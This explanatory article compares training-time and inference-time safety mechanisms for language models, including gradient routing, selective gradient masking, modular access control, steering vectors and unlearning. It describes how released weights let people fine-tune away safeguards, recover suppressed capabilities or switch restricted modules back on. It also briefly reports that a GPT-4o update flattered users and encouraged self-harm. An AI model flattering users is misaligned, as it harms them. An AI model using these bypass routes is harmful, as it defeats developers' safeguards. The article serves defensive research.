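# Safety mechanisms that act on gradients during training and mechanisms that act at inference

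## Training, inference and the two kinds of release

Developers use many methods to keep large language models from doing harm. Some act during training, and others act at inference, that is, each time the finished model runs. A gradient-only mechanism changes the corrections that training makes to a model's parameters and leaves the model's ordinary computation alone. One example is gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. An inference-time mechanism may steer the model's internal state while it computes, or filter the text that goes in and comes out. Either kind of method can work well when the developer runs the model and fail when someone else does, so it helps to know how a model learns and runs, and what people receive when a developer releases one.

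### Parameters, activations and the forward pass

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Nearly all current models share a design called the transformer. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. This model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and first looks up a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. Each list then passes through sixteen blocks of identical design.

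The list has a name, the residual stream. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, adopt the common picture of it as a communication channel, with every layer reading from it and writing into it. "Writing" here just means addition. Inside a block, 32 attention heads go first. A head compares the current token's position with the earlier ones and brings information across from those that bear on it, and a further matrix mixes what the heads produce and adds it to the stream. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 4,096 hidden units, passes these through a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 1,024 numbers, and adds the result. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block with stream *x* does this:

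*x* ← *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x* ← *x* + *W*₂ · *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are parameters. Each block has about 12.6 million of them, two thirds in the MLP. Most of the parameters outside the blocks are in the token lookup table.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, such as the value of one hidden unit at one position. They change with every prompt, while the parameters stay the same. Researchers use "ablation" for setting either to zero, but zeroing an activation affects one run, and zeroing parameters affects every later run.

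A forward pass is one complete run from tokens to output. It produces a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass. This process is called inference, and it changes no parameters.

### The loss, the backward pass and the optimiser step

Training needs a score for how wrong a forward pass was. The standard score is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. At a loss of 3, the model gives the right token a typical probability of one in twenty, and at a loss of 2, about one in seven.

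Backpropagation then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It starts at the loss and goes backwards through the computation, using the chain rule from calculus. For any intermediate quantity *v*, which feeds into later quantities *u*,

∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ (∂*L*/∂*u*) · (∂*u*/∂*v*), summed over every such *u*.

This backward pass produces the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. An optimiser uses the gradient to change the parameters. In its simplest form, the optimiser step is θ ← θ − η*g*, where θ is the parameters, *g* is the gradient and η is a small number called the learning rate. Shilov and colleagues trained their Wikipedia model for 9,689 optimiser steps, each on a batch of 512 stretches of text.

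Their optimiser, AdamW, is more elaborate than the formula. It moves each parameter according to a running average of recent gradients and also shrinks it slightly at every step. So a parameter can still move when its gradient on the current batch is zero, which makes it harder to shield from that batch. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this by giving each part of the network its own AdamW optimiser and stepping only the optimisers for the parts that the batch should update.

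Between the backward pass and the optimiser step, a developer can delete, shrink or redirect parts of the gradient while the forward pass runs as usual. Gradients exist only during training, so any effect that remains after training ends must be in the parameters.

Several kinds of training use the same forward pass, backward pass and optimiser step. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large and varied body of text. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, and most of what a model knows comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues from the base model's parameters with a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical notes or examples of polite refusal. Because the training steps are the same, anyone who can run them can also fine-tune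 in the opposite direction. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward replaces the known next token. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the updates make well-rewarded answers more likely. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters, and it may not require much text. The report mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned with as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher.

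### What an outsider can see and change

In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and people reach the model through an app or an API. Outsiders see the text the model returns and can change only the text they send. The developer controls everything in between, so it can filter prompts, steer activations, watch for abuse, cut off a user or quickly replace the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

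Hosted fine-tuning gives outsiders more control over a model. The outsider supplies training data and the host runs the training, so the outsider can change the model's parameters without handling them directly. How much the outsider decides varies between services. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, describes a service that lets users bring their own loss and rewards as well as their own data. According to the company's *Tinker* announcement of December 2025, anyone can sign up, and the models then available included the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI, by contrast, is restricting access. It told developers on 7 May 2026 that its self-serve fine-tuning would change. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they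 have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. A host can at least inspect the data, refuse a job or close the service. Still, Casper and colleagues point out that several studies have shown models to be vulnerable to tampering through fine-tuning APIs, so keeping the weights private offers little protection if outsiders can choose the training data.

An open-weight release publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish this from open source, because the developer usually keeps the training data and the training pipeline private. Anyone with a copy can read every parameter, record every activation, compute gradients and train the model further, but may know little about how it was originally trained. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model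 (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses the host's controls over every downloaded copy, including monitoring, rate limits, revoking access and updating safeguards. A filter released with the weights is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back after releasing them. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosted model whose weights were stolen would be in much the same position, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case was known as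 of December 2025.

Advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the proprietary frontier, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They can also be very large. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, with full weights available. Size gives a little protection, because running and fine-tuning such a model takes serious computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier, the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That conclusion seems right when people must run the model themselves. Services that fine-tune trillion-parameter models on request lower the barrier, though they also let a host monitor users again.

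### Forget data, retain data and the trouble with loss

Researchers need examples of an ability to test whether a model lacks it. Forget data are examples of what the model should not be able to do, and retain data are examples of what it should still be able to do. The forget data often cover a harmless subject, because the aim is to test the method. Cloud and colleagues trained on children's stories. Their forget set was every story with a word such as "forest" or "tree", a fifth of the training data, and their retain set was the rest. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic labels to select the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, as their forget data.

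Labels like these separate knowledge imperfectly, because a chemistry article may teach some biology and a classifier will be unsure about many documents. Shilov and colleagues therefore also provide for unlabelled data that could belong on either side. Testing has the same problem. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) argues that a forget set may only partly represent the knowledge that someone wants removed, since other documents can carry the same information. A model might then do badly on the forget set and still retain the knowledge.

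Researchers usually test whether a capability is missing by measuring cross-entropy loss on forget data held back from training. This loss should be high, while loss on retain data stays low. Researchers use loss mostly for practical reasons, since training already computes it, it changes smoothly, and it works on models too small to do well on any test of knowledge. Shilov and colleagues say they relied on loss because their models were not large enough for meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge.

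Raw loss is hard to interpret, because going from 3 to 2 takes far more computing than going from 10 to 9. Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training where it had the same loss, and divide the computing used up to that point by the total for the full run. A ratio of 1 means no loss of ability, and 0 would be ideal for forget data. How close a model comes to 0 depends heavily on the data. In one of their experiments with short stories, a model that had seen no stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because predicting such a story mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English and storytelling. Biology on Wikipedia is easier to separate from the rest of the data. When Shilov and colleagues made a similar conversion, models trained without the biology articles did only as well on biology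 as an ordinary model does after about 5% of the full computing. A forget loss therefore means little on its own, and is usually compared with the loss of a model trained from scratch without the forget data, a method called data filtering.

Even with that comparison, a high loss can be misleading. A model could retain its ability in Spanish but give every Spanish word a tiny probability. Its loss on Spanish would be very high, yet one crude correction to those probabilities would restore much of the ability. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues train a single adjustment for each vocabulary entry before they measure the loss. A few extreme values can also raise the average. If nine tokens in ten have a loss of 2 and the tenth has a loss of 22, the mean is 4, even though most of the text is as predictable as before. Shilov and colleagues checked the individual tokens and found that their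 method had raised the loss broadly across biology text, not just on a few tokens. Some unevenness is natural, however, because the loss should rise most on specialist terms. In three sentences that Roland and colleagues picked as illustrations, it rose on terms like "viral" and "fission" and hardly changed on function words.

Other objections concern what loss and output tests can show. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that models with similar loss can make conflicting predictions, so matching a filtered model's loss does not establish that a model behaves like it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines internal activations, which can still contain recoverable traces of the forget data even when a model passes every output-level test of forgetting. This is the difference between suppressing a capability, which hides it but leaves it in the weights, and removing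 it from the weights.

A single measurement of loss cannot show whether an ability is absent or only suppressed, but a relearning test gives better evidence. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on a small sample of forget data (512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, in their larger experiments) and record the lowest loss it reaches. If the ability returns quickly, it was probably there all along. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary, and expect that even a filtered model would partly recover the ability with much more data or computing. Shilov and colleagues concede that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks or show conclusively that a dangerous capability is gone.

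A relearning test in effect tries out what anyone can do with downloaded weights. They can run the model without its output filter, and they can continue training from the parameters that a gradient-only mechanism produced. Releasing weights therefore raises the question of how much protection remains from a safeguard that was present only in training or is present only at run time.

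## What it means to act only on gradients

Whether a safeguard survives the release of a model's weights depends on what it changed, and the labels "training" and "run time" are enough to tell only in simple cases. A developer might mask gradients during pretraining, delete some neurons afterwards, and then switch on other parts of the network for approved customers. Calling all of this a training method would obscure the deletion and the switching, which determine who can undo the safeguard.

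### Three questions for any mechanism

We can classify safety mechanisms by when they act (during training, once after training, or every time the model runs), what they change directly, and which part of the system maintains their effect after release.

A mechanism can directly change the gradient, the forward pass used in training, the stored weights, or the serving code, which is the software a host runs around the model. Because all training changes the weights through the optimiser, "stored weights" here refers only to edits made outside the optimiser, such as deleting neurons. If a mechanism's effect remains when someone else runs the weight file with ordinary software, the effect is in the weights; otherwise, it came from the serving code.

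A mechanism is gradient-only if it changes the optimiser's update without changing the forward pass. To test this, one can run a single training step with and without the mechanism, using the same parameters and the same batch of data, and check that the model's outputs are the same but the updates differ. The outputs match only at that step, because the different updates produce different parameters, which change all later outputs.

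A penalty added to the loss counts as acting only on gradients, because the loss is computed from the model's output and isn't part of it. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning technique, also counts. It reverses the update on the data to be forgotten so that the loss on that data rises. Data filtering doesn't count, because it changes the training batch.

A training-only intervention is any change a developer makes during training that is absent when the model is used. This wider class includes changes to the training forward pass or prompts.

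### Stopping a gradient without changing a value

Deep-learning software makes gradient-only methods easy through an operation called stop-gradient. In the PyTorch library it has the name "detach". It returns a number unchanged, but the backward pass treats that number as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. Cloud and colleagues build their routing code on one line:

output = mask · act + (1 − mask) · detach(act)

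A mechanism that acts only on gradients can replace an activation, `act`, with `mask * act + (1 - mask) * detach(act)`, where `mask` is a number the developer chooses for each piece of data. In the forward pass, `detach(act)` equals `act`, so the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask. In the backward pass, `detach(act)` is treated as a constant, so the derivative of the sum with respect to `act` is the mask. Suppose the activation is 3, the mask is 0.25 and a gradient of 2 arrives from the later layers. The forward value is still 0.75 + 2.25 = 3, but a gradient of only 0.5 passes back. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 blocks the gradient entirely.

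The mask can also be negative. The gradient reversal layer, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, as the formula does with a mask of −λ. The paper's network included a domain classifier, which was trained to predict what kind of source an input came from. Reversing the classifier's gradient trained the earlier layers to make the sources harder to tell apart. No ordinary function has both properties, since a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1. The paper therefore calls the layer a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible definitions, one for each direction.

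Blocking the gradient at an activation doesn't stop every parameter connected to it from learning. Suppose a hidden unit in an MLP has value *h* and feeds the next matrix, *W*₂. With a stop-gradient on *h*, the weights that produced *h* receive no gradient. But the weights in *W*₂ that read *h* still learn from the data, because their gradient is the gradient at the output multiplied by *h*, which doesn't pass through the block. The block also changes the gradient that earlier layers receive.

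Shilov and colleagues cite both effects as reasons to mask parameter gradients instead. They run the backward pass normally, then set the protected parameters' gradients to zero just before the optimiser step. Both approaches act only on gradients, but they protect different parameters.

### Routing methods that do more than route

Gradient routing by itself meets the test for a gradient-only mechanism, but it does not remove any capability. It determines where in the network the capability is located. When training ends, the neurons that learned from the forget data are still in the network and still take part in every forward pass, so a developer who published the weights at that point would publish the capability too.

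Expand-Route-Ablate, the procedure that Cloud and colleagues use for unlearning, acts only on gradients during its routing step. The developer adds neurons to chosen layers, trains the enlarged network with forget data routed to the new neurons, and then deletes those neurons. Routing leaves the forward pass intact, but the deletion directly edits the stored weights and is followed by a very short fine-tuning on retain data to repair the damage. The protection depends on the deletion, so it is already in the weights when the model is released.

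Selective gradient masking, the variant from Shilov and colleagues, does not act only on gradients, despite its name. On labelled forget data it only masks gradients, but on labelled retain data it sets the forget parameters to zero in the forward pass, to train the model to work without them. This changes the outputs the model computes from the same parameters and batch, so the method fails the test. In the Wikipedia experiment, this applied to only a tenth of the non-biology data, and the rest went through ordinary training. The method as a whole intervenes on both the forward and backward passes, but only during training, and the forget parameters are deleted afterwards.

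The modular method of Roland and colleagues is harder to place, because one trained network can end up in two classes. Its MLP layers have a core and several small modules, one per restricted subject, and a layer's output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *m*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *E*ᵢ is the core or a module and *m*ᵢ is a switch, set to 1 or 0. The core is always on. Training sets the switches according to the subject of the batch, so it alters the forward pass as well as the updates. After training, a host can keep all the modules and set the switches separately for each customer. With four modules, that gives sixteen combinations from one set of weights.

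Used this way, the restriction is an inference-time mechanism enforced by the serving code. Anyone who obtained the full weight file could set every switch to 1. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's contribution from zero to one restored its capability to the level of an ordinary model. If the developer instead deletes the modules before an open-weight release, the restriction is built into the weights. Training is identical in the two cases, so knowing how a developer trained a model isn't enough to determine what a leak would expose.

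### Training conditions that later disappear

Some methods change the model's activations only during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, the developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, to the residual stream while fine-tuning, then removes it before the model is used. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the gradients push the weights less towards producing it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with inference-time steering, which subtracts the same vector as the model generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. The same vector can therefore be used in either class of mechanism, depending on when the developer applies it.

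Inoculation prompting does something similar by changing the training prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leave the training answers unchanged, and use normal prompts after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that the technique needs no change to the training objective or intervention on the model's internals.

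Both methods change the forward pass during training, so neither acts only on gradients. Their gradients differ from those of ordinary fine-tuning only because the forward pass differs. Both methods operate only during training, so their effects remain in the weights.

### Merging a run-time vector into the weights

A steering vector, in its basic form, is a fixed list of numbers that the serving code adds to a model's activations at every run. That looks like a clear inference-time mechanism. But many layers compute *Wx* + *b*, and adding a constant vector *v* with strength α gives

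*Wx* + *b* + α*v* = *Wx* + (*b* + α*v*).

Replacing the offset *b* with *b* + α*v* produces exactly the same outputs without any steering code. For example, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steers a model at run time by nudging selected attention heads in directions associated with truthful answers. However many heads the method adjusts, the nudges in each layer sum to one constant vector, which can be added to the bias of the layer's output projection. The paper links to a downloadable, stand-alone Llama 2 model with these vectors already built into its weights.

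Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A matrix maps zero to zero, so changing *W* alone cannot add a constant. Adding a constant requires a bias term, which would have to be added to a model that lacks one in the right place.

Glass and colleagues instead embed steering that scales what is already there. To remove a direction *d*, a list of numbers with length one, from an activation *h*, the serving code would compute *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*). Here *d*ᵀ*h* measures how much of *h* lies along *d*. Since *h* is itself the product of a matrix *W* and some earlier activation, the same result comes from storing

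*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

in place of *W*. To clear the direction from the whole residual stream, the developer makes this edit to every matrix that writes into it.

*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives the general rule that a steering operation can be folded into a linear layer if and only if it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The paper's method scores how strongly an activation *x* expresses a concept, using a quadratic function with matrix *P* and vector *p*, and moves *x* along the gradient of that score. The gradient of a quadratic is affine, so the steered activation is (*I* + 2α*P*)*x* + α*p*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The whole operation can therefore be folded into new values of *W* and *b*, even though the steering direction varies with the input.

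They also prove that if the score is more complicated than a quadratic, this kind of steering is not affine and needs its own computation at every run. A rule such as "steer only if a classifier flags the prompt" isn't affine either, and neither is a filter that reads the finished text. This matters for open-weight release because a developer can publish a merged vector as part of the model, while a conditional rule or a filter stays a separate piece of code.

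Training can change a model in much the same way as a run-time method, so it isn't necessarily deeper. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, learns a small addition to a weight matrix. In its smallest version, the addition is **ba**ᵀ, the product of two vectors. As *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) observes, this adds the fixed direction **b** to the activations in an amount that depends on the input, which makes it a steering vector with a variable strength.

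An effect stored in the weights isn't necessarily permanent. Glass and colleagues embedded an edit in five models that shortened their answers from 108 tokens to 61 on average, then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data. Three kept their short answers, one drifted most of the way back, and SOLAR-10.7B returned fully to its original length. Across all the runs in the study, which also covered a second behaviour, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. The edit remained almost intact, and other changes to the weights counteracted its effect.

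### Suppression and removal

Where an effect is stored does not determine whether a capability is gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the parameters, from suppression, which aims to keep information out of the outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and uses a model trained on filtered data as the standard for removal.

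Because that standard is about data, a model can meet it perfectly and still have a skill that the remaining data teach. Safety is mostly about capability, so removing a dangerous capability has to mean that the weights no longer hold it, wherever it came from.

Training can easily suppress a feature without removing it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows this in a small model that represents two features, A and B, as opposite directions on a single axis. Deleting the axis would remove both. Training the output stage can instead make the output for B small and keep A working, while leaving the earlier layer that encodes B unchanged. This suppression is entirely in the weights and requires no serving code, but B can still be recovered.

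Larger systems show the same pattern. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers and, for most of them, restored much of the supposedly forgotten information by steering internal features at run time. *SoK* (2025) classifies unlearning methods for language models by their intended effect, and puts gradient ascent among those meant to remove information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies methods by what they achieve, and puts most gradient-based ones at its lowest level, behavioural suppression. Results seem a better guide than intent, since an update meant to remove information can end up only suppressing it.

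Training-only methods can also leave some of the unwanted behaviour in place. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation prevented broad misbehaviour under normal prompts, but some system prompts still brought it out. With the strongest preventative steering that Tang and colleagues tried, all three models still scored at least 70% for hallucination.

Run-time mechanisms differ in where they intervene. An output filter discards a harmful answer after the model has computed it. Switching off one of Roland and colleagues' modules stops that part of the network from contributing at all, which for a customer of the hosted model has the same result as deleting it. Both count as suppression because the stored weights still hold the capability. A clever prompt might get past the filter, but it can't activate a module that is switched off.

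The table applies the three questions to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it changes directly | What carries its effect after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing with no deletion | Training | Gradient | Weights, which still hold the capability |
| Expand-Route-Ablate | Training, then one edit | Gradient; stored weights | Weights |
| Selective gradient masking | Training, then one edit | Gradient; training forward pass; stored weights | Weights |
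| Routed modules, switched by the host | Training and every run | Gradient; training forward pass; serving code | Serving code; the weights still hold the capability |
| Routed modules, deleted before release | Training, then one edit | Gradient; training forward pass; stored weights | Weights |
| Preventative steering | Fine-tuning | Training forward pass | Weights |
| Inoculation prompting | Fine-tuning | Training forward pass, through the prompt | Weights |
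| Constant steering vector | Every run | Serving code | Serving code |
| The same vector merged into a bias | One edit after training | Stored weights | Weights |
| Conditional steering | Every run | Serving code | Serving code |
| Output filter | Every run | Serving code | Serving code |

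## Gradient routing and the place where a network learns

In ordinary training, every document can change every parameter. Knowledge of virology ends up in the same weights as knowledge of grammar, so a developer who later tries to delete one will damage the other. Gradient routing avoids this by confining knowledge of the dangerous subject to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Data filtering is simpler, but the case for routing is strongest when some dangerous documents are unlabelled.

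### The routed derivative

Cloud and colleagues take the chain rule of ordinary backpropagation and attach a number α to every connection in the computation. For training example *i*, the routed derivative of the loss with respect to an intermediate quantity *v*, marked with a tilde, is

∂̃*L*/∂̃*v* = Σ αᵢ(*v*,*u*) · (∂̃*L*/∂̃*u*) · (∂*u*/∂*v*), summed over every *u* that *v* feeds into.

The calculation starts at the loss, where the derivative is 1, and works backwards. Each α works like the mask in the stop-gradient code, so it has no effect on the forward pass. The α values multiply along each path, so a gradient that crosses two connections with α = 0.5 is reduced to a quarter of its size. Because α depends on *i*, two documents in the same batch can have different masks and update different parts of the network.

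In practice, a developer sets α on only a few connections. In one small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the gradients from digits 0 to 4 through the first sixteen numbers and those from 5 to 9 through the rest. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This result depended on both routing and a penalty on large values among the 32 numbers, which was added to push the two halves to specialise.

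Another test used a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", the mask let gradients through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the token most closely aligned with that entry was "California", but "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top of the list, although none of them had been routed. Adding a single number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California. Routing one token had captured a broader concept, which is encouraging for cases where labels are incomplete.

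### A network with two parameters

For example, this can happen in a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that predicts *a* + *b*. On forget data the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(*a* + *b* − 1)². Both parameters start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. The developer plans to delete *b* after training, so labelled forget data is allowed to update only *b*. The derivative of the loss with respect to either parameter is *a* + *b* − 1, and the mask sets it to 0 for *a*.

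| Training example | *a* | *b* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled forget data | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labelled forget data | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled forget data | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |

The third example is forget data that the labels missed, so it updates both parameters. Because *b* already supplies 0.75 of the answer, the remaining error is 0.25, and each parameter gains 0.125. Deleting *b* leaves a model that predicts 0.125. Filtering would have removed the two labelled examples, so training on the unlabelled one would have started with *a* at 0 and an error of 1. This would have raised *a* to 0.5, four times its value under gradient routing.

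Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that routing some of the data creates features in the reserved region that also help predict similar unrouted data, which leaves the rest of the network with a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

Absorption can also fail in this example. If the unlabelled example comes first, both parameters jump to 0.5 and the routing comes too late. If *b* is switched off whenever a label is missing, the error is again 1, and *a* learns as much as it would in the filtered model. Something like this happens in DEMix, an older modular design with a separate expert MLP for each domain, only one of which runs at a time. Cloud and colleagues trained a DEMix model and deleted its forget expert. Unless every label was present, the loss on forget data went down instead of up.

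Absorption can also hurt the developer. If the third example had been harmless text that needed the same prediction, *b* would have absorbed most of that learning too, and deleting *b* would have removed a harmless ability.

### Why a mask is not a hidden penalty

A developer might hope to get the same effect by adding a suitable penalty to the loss and training normally. In general this is impossible, and the two-parameter model is enough to prove it. For any smooth loss, the *a* entry of the gradient must change with *b* at the same rate as the *b* entry changes with *a*, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. In ordinary training on this example, both rates are 1. The masked gradient is

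(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

Its first entry changes with *b* at a rate of 0, and its second changes with *a* at a rate of 1. These rates differ, so no loss function has this as its gradient.

The exception is when *a* never moves during training. The mask then amounts to training *b* alone, which has an ordinary loss. In gradient routing, other data keep moving *a*, so the exception doesn't apply, and a developer can't assume that routed training will settle at the minimum of some combined loss, as people often do when reasoning about penalties.

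### Expand-Route-Ablate

Expand-Route-Ablate, a 2024 procedure, adds neurons for the forget data and later deletes them. On selected tokens in the forget stories, it lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in certain layers and can make it negative. A negative rate pushes those neurons to predict the tokens worse. The other layers learn from the forget stories as usual, so the procedure only partly confines that learning to the added neurons.

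Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and hid different shares of the forget labels. Whenever some labels were missing, the procedure raised the loss on forget stories more than filtering did. In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) reports increases of about 0.5 for the procedure and 0.3 for filtering with half the labels, and 0.25 and 0.15 with a quarter of them. Routing also made the model worse at the retain stories, and routing more data made it worse still. Cloud and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights, which makes this trade-off hard to tune.

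Their larger test is weaker evidence than it first appears. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not precise. The increase was larger on biology than on web text only after 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of retraining on two biology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Part of that gap may come from the unequal retraining, because two documents are a poor basis for relearning biology. Still, the biology loss rose almost as much on tokens that the developers hadn't routed, which fits the California result.

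### Selective gradient masking and leakage

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is Shilov and colleagues' December 2025 version of gradient routing. It masks parameter gradients in every block and switches off the forget parameters on labelled retain data, which also limits the harmful kind of absorption described above. The model trains normally on unlabelled documents, which are meant to be the ones a classifier is unsure about.

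To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block, and moved a share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. At every share above zero, SGTM ended with a higher Spanish loss than filtering, but it also learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of training.

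They also measured how much Spanish had reached the parameters that remained. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish to find the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model after deletion. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its Spanish loss after deletion matched that of an ordinary model trained on only about 965,000. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, here about 1/150. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains as usual on any document the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was consistently lower in larger models, from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

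The figure of 1 in 150 probably makes the method look better than it is. Shilov and colleagues calculated leakage from raw loss, without the per-token adjustment they use in their other results, so any crude distortion of the output probabilities would make leakage look smaller. Spanish and English also share little vocabulary, so they should be much easier to separate than dangerous and harmless virology.

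Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They switched off all masking in a trained SGTM model and measured how strongly each kind of text would update each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish text mostly updated the forget parameters, but English text updated the retain parameters only slightly more strongly than Spanish text did. This is less separation than expected given the low leakage. They infer that the direction of an update must matter as well as its size, but they didn't test this.

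### What SGTM costs

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to compare SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removes biology articles, and the strict filter also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They express each final loss as a compute penalty, where a 5% penalty corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.95.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
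|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | about 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | about 95% |

The general penalty for SGTM is 5% in this comparison and 6% elsewhere in the paper. The gap between routing and filtering is wider than 5% because the filters have negative penalties. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on other articles in place of those removed. On general subjects, the weakly filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with 10% more compute. SGTM compares well with the original routing method, which masks activations. On the same task, the original method finished roughly where the weakly filtered model had been after 20% of its training.

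Even before its forget parameters were deleted, the standard SGTM model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it had never learned most of the biology that the reserved units were meant to hold. This is fine for a developer who only wants to remove biology, but bad for one who also hopes to sell the full model to a medical laboratory. Shilov and colleagues got a better balance by reserving 256 hidden units instead of 64 and letting biology text update some shared parameters. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after it.

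### Modules for several subjects

Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a modular design, in July 2026. In GRAM, the core also learns from restricted data. On each batch of virology data, for example, the virology module always updates, and the core updates with a probability that the developer chooses. This probability was one half in the main experiments on real text.

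In tests on short stories, the compute ratio on forgotten categories was 0.69 when the core never learned from restricted categories. It rose to 0.89, close to an ordinary model, when the core always learned from them. Between these two settings, performance improved from 0.90 to 0.97 on the core data and from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained categories. Isolation reduces general ability because restricted documents also contain ordinary material that the core would otherwise learn from.

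A second setting controls how often a random module runs during ordinary batches. If a module never runs, the core works well alone (0.98), but its score drops to 0.87 when a customer's module is switched on. If a module always runs, the core comes to depend on the modules, and its score drops to 0.79 when they are all deleted. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

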